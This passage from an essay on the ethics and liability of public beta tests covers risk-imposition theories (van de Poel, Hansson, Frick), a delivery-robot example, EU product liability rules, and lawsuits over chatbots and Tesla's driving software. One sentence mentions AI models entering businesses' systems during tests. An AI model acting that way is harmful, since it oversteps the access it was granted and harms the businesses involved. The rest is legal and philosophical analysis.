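| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks; monitoring; willingness to adapt or stop; containment; gradual growth; flexibility; no loss of society's resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; democratic approval; influence over the experiment; the ability to withdraw |
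| Justice | Protection for vulnerable people; a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm, or compensation |

Tesla's 2021 beta did poorly on several of these conditions. Its competitors had found more careful ways to learn, and people outside the cars had not been informed and could not withdraw. Van de Poel asks for a reasonable expectation of benefit rather than proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, because developers of new technology often can't estimate either. A firm that has forecast its failures has less claim to this leniency because it can make at least part of the comparison.

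Hansson offers a more general criterion in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to have others put one at risk, which he says can be overridden if the risk belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic is a plausible example. A cyclist accepts some danger from delivery vans and benefits from the deliveries, while the van driver accepts similar dangers from others. Hansson does not require every risk to benefit the person exposed to it, but nobody should mainly bear risks for other people's benefit.

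Johann Frick's philosophy paper *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends imposing small risks on people. Contractualism is a moral theory that forbids an act if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh one person's serious complaint. This seems to rule out almost every useful technology, because each will eventually kill someone.

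Frick avoids that result by judging people's complaints by their prospects at the time of the decision. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. With one vaccine they will all survive, but each will have a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors choose the second vaccine, but every child has reason to want it beforehand, so Frick thinks it is permissible for the doctors to choose it.

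Critics reply that not knowing in advance which children would die does not make those children's complaint small. Frick accepts that such ignorance cannot justify every plan. Suppose a lottery would pick a few children for lethal experiments that produced a cure for the rest. Before the draw, the plan might improve every child's chance of survival, but afterward somebody would have to kill a particular child. Frick therefore requires that each stage of a plan be justifiable to the people it affects, given what is known about them at that stage.

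### A delivery robot in a town of 200,000

Suppose a firm wants to test delivery robots on a town's pavements for six months. It expects the robots to knock down two people on average, breaking a bone each time, so the chance of at least one such injury is about 86%. Averaged over 200,000 residents, the risk is one in 100,000 each, and everyone gets cheap deliveries in return. Frick's view would probably permit the test, even though the firm is very likely to hurt somebody.

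However, the average may hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose 20,000 of the residents are frail or have poor sight, and the firm expects one of the two injuries to occur in this group. Each of them faces a risk of one in 20,000, nine times that of other residents. Suppose also that the robots travel through the whole town but deliver to only half of it. A blind woman in the other half faces the higher risk but receives no deliveries.

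A pedestrian who is exposed to a firm's delivery robots during a public beta, but whose street gets no deliveries, can reasonably reject the plan. Under contractualism, the firm can't answer her by adding up everyone else's convenience. It could lower her risk by slowing the robots to a crawl near pedestrians, or give her a share of the benefit by extending deliveries to her street. She might still object after getting deliveries if a cheap speed limit would have prevented most of the danger.

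Now suppose that in the third week the firm discovers that its robots do not recognize white canes. Its original calculation treated every frail or poorly sighted resident alike, but the firm now knows that people who use white canes are in the most danger. On Frick's test, it has to justify to them its decision to continue, and it can no longer do so by citing the average risk to the town. It should keep the robots off the pavements until it has fixed the fault.

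Hansson's criterion accounts for the combined risk from many firms, which this calculation leaves out. If a hundred firms each imposed a risk of one in 100,000, each could call its own risk negligible, but together they would expose every resident to a risk of about one in 1,000. No single firm can assess that total, so a town that wanted to protect its residents would need to keep count of the tests itself.

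### Disliking the word "experiment"

People's objections to a test are not always a good guide to whether it is fair. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, shows this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, others that the director put up posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one approach or the other to see which worked better. Many people thought the experiment was inappropriate, though people generally accepted either approach when the director imposed it on everyone. The researchers found similar reactions in other areas, including the design of self-driving cars.

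A company that releases an update to everyone may face less criticism than one that admits it is comparing two versions, even though the second company is more likely to find out whether the update hurts people. This gives firms a reason to keep quiet about their tests. The AI Act adds a legal incentive, because a developer that calls its system a test may need people's consent, while one that puts a general assistant straight on the market does not.

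The evidence is mixed. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found in *Critical Condition* (2019) that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst option. In any case, Meyer and colleagues' result does little to justify a beta that a firm expects to do harm, because their participants were objecting to a comparison between two harmless options. Pedestrians near a Tesla running beta software were exposed to an option that many of them would have refused if asked.

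### What a beta disclaimer can exclude

Firms also use disclaimers to settle who pays when a beta fails. A company can often disclaim any promise that its beta will work, and limit what it owes a business for lost time or profits. A clear warning may also help it argue that an injured user was partly to blame. But American product liability law generally doesn't let the seller of a new product use a disclaimer to block a personal injury claim, and a contract can't take away the rights of a bystander who never signed it. For software, the harder issue is often whether a court will treat it as a product.

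The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Products released earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Under the new directive, anyone who suffers an injury can claim, whether or not they used the product. They must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, which could matter in cases about chatbots.

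A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. According to the directive's preamble, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A beta label may affect what safety people are entitled to expect, but it can't exempt the company from liability.

The directive still allows manufacturers a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge available, though member states may remove it in some circumstances. The defence resembles the argument that no test finds everything, but it would not cover an expected failure of a known kind.

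The new rules still don't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business, and companies can't claim under them at all. The businesses whose systems AI models entered during tests would therefore have to rely on other laws. A pedestrian hit by a test car that its developer had never supplied to anyone would also have to look elsewhere, but ordinary negligence law and compulsory motor insurance would usually apply.

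### The lawsuits so far

American courts have the most experience with lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, but they have settled few of the main questions. The family of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, sued Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI*, so the case produced no verdict.

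The Raine suit is now one of the ChatGPT cases in a coordinated proceeding, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more. More were filed in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs. The states' suits, by contrast, mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, so the states can challenge its marketing without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

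Some of the chatbot cases concern people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while the California courts dealt with the coordinated cases. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that whether a company failed to warn depends on the specific risks it knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In both cases, a central legal question is what harm the company foresaw, and to whom.

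Tesla has settled several cases before a jury could decide them. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 in a crash involving Full Self-Driving (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*; Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The settlement left open how much responsibility a carmaker has to a bystander when a customer is testing its software. Tesla also settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, hit a parked fire truck. At trial, jurors would have heard about Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

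One jury has ruled in favor of bystanders harmed in a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to find his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that jurors found Tesla 33% responsible despite the driver's distraction. They awarded $42.6 million to compensate the victims and $200 million to punish the company.

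Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber wants the appeals court to throw out the verdict, which it says would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in cars. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama, and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. A month earlier, Florida had sued OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT.
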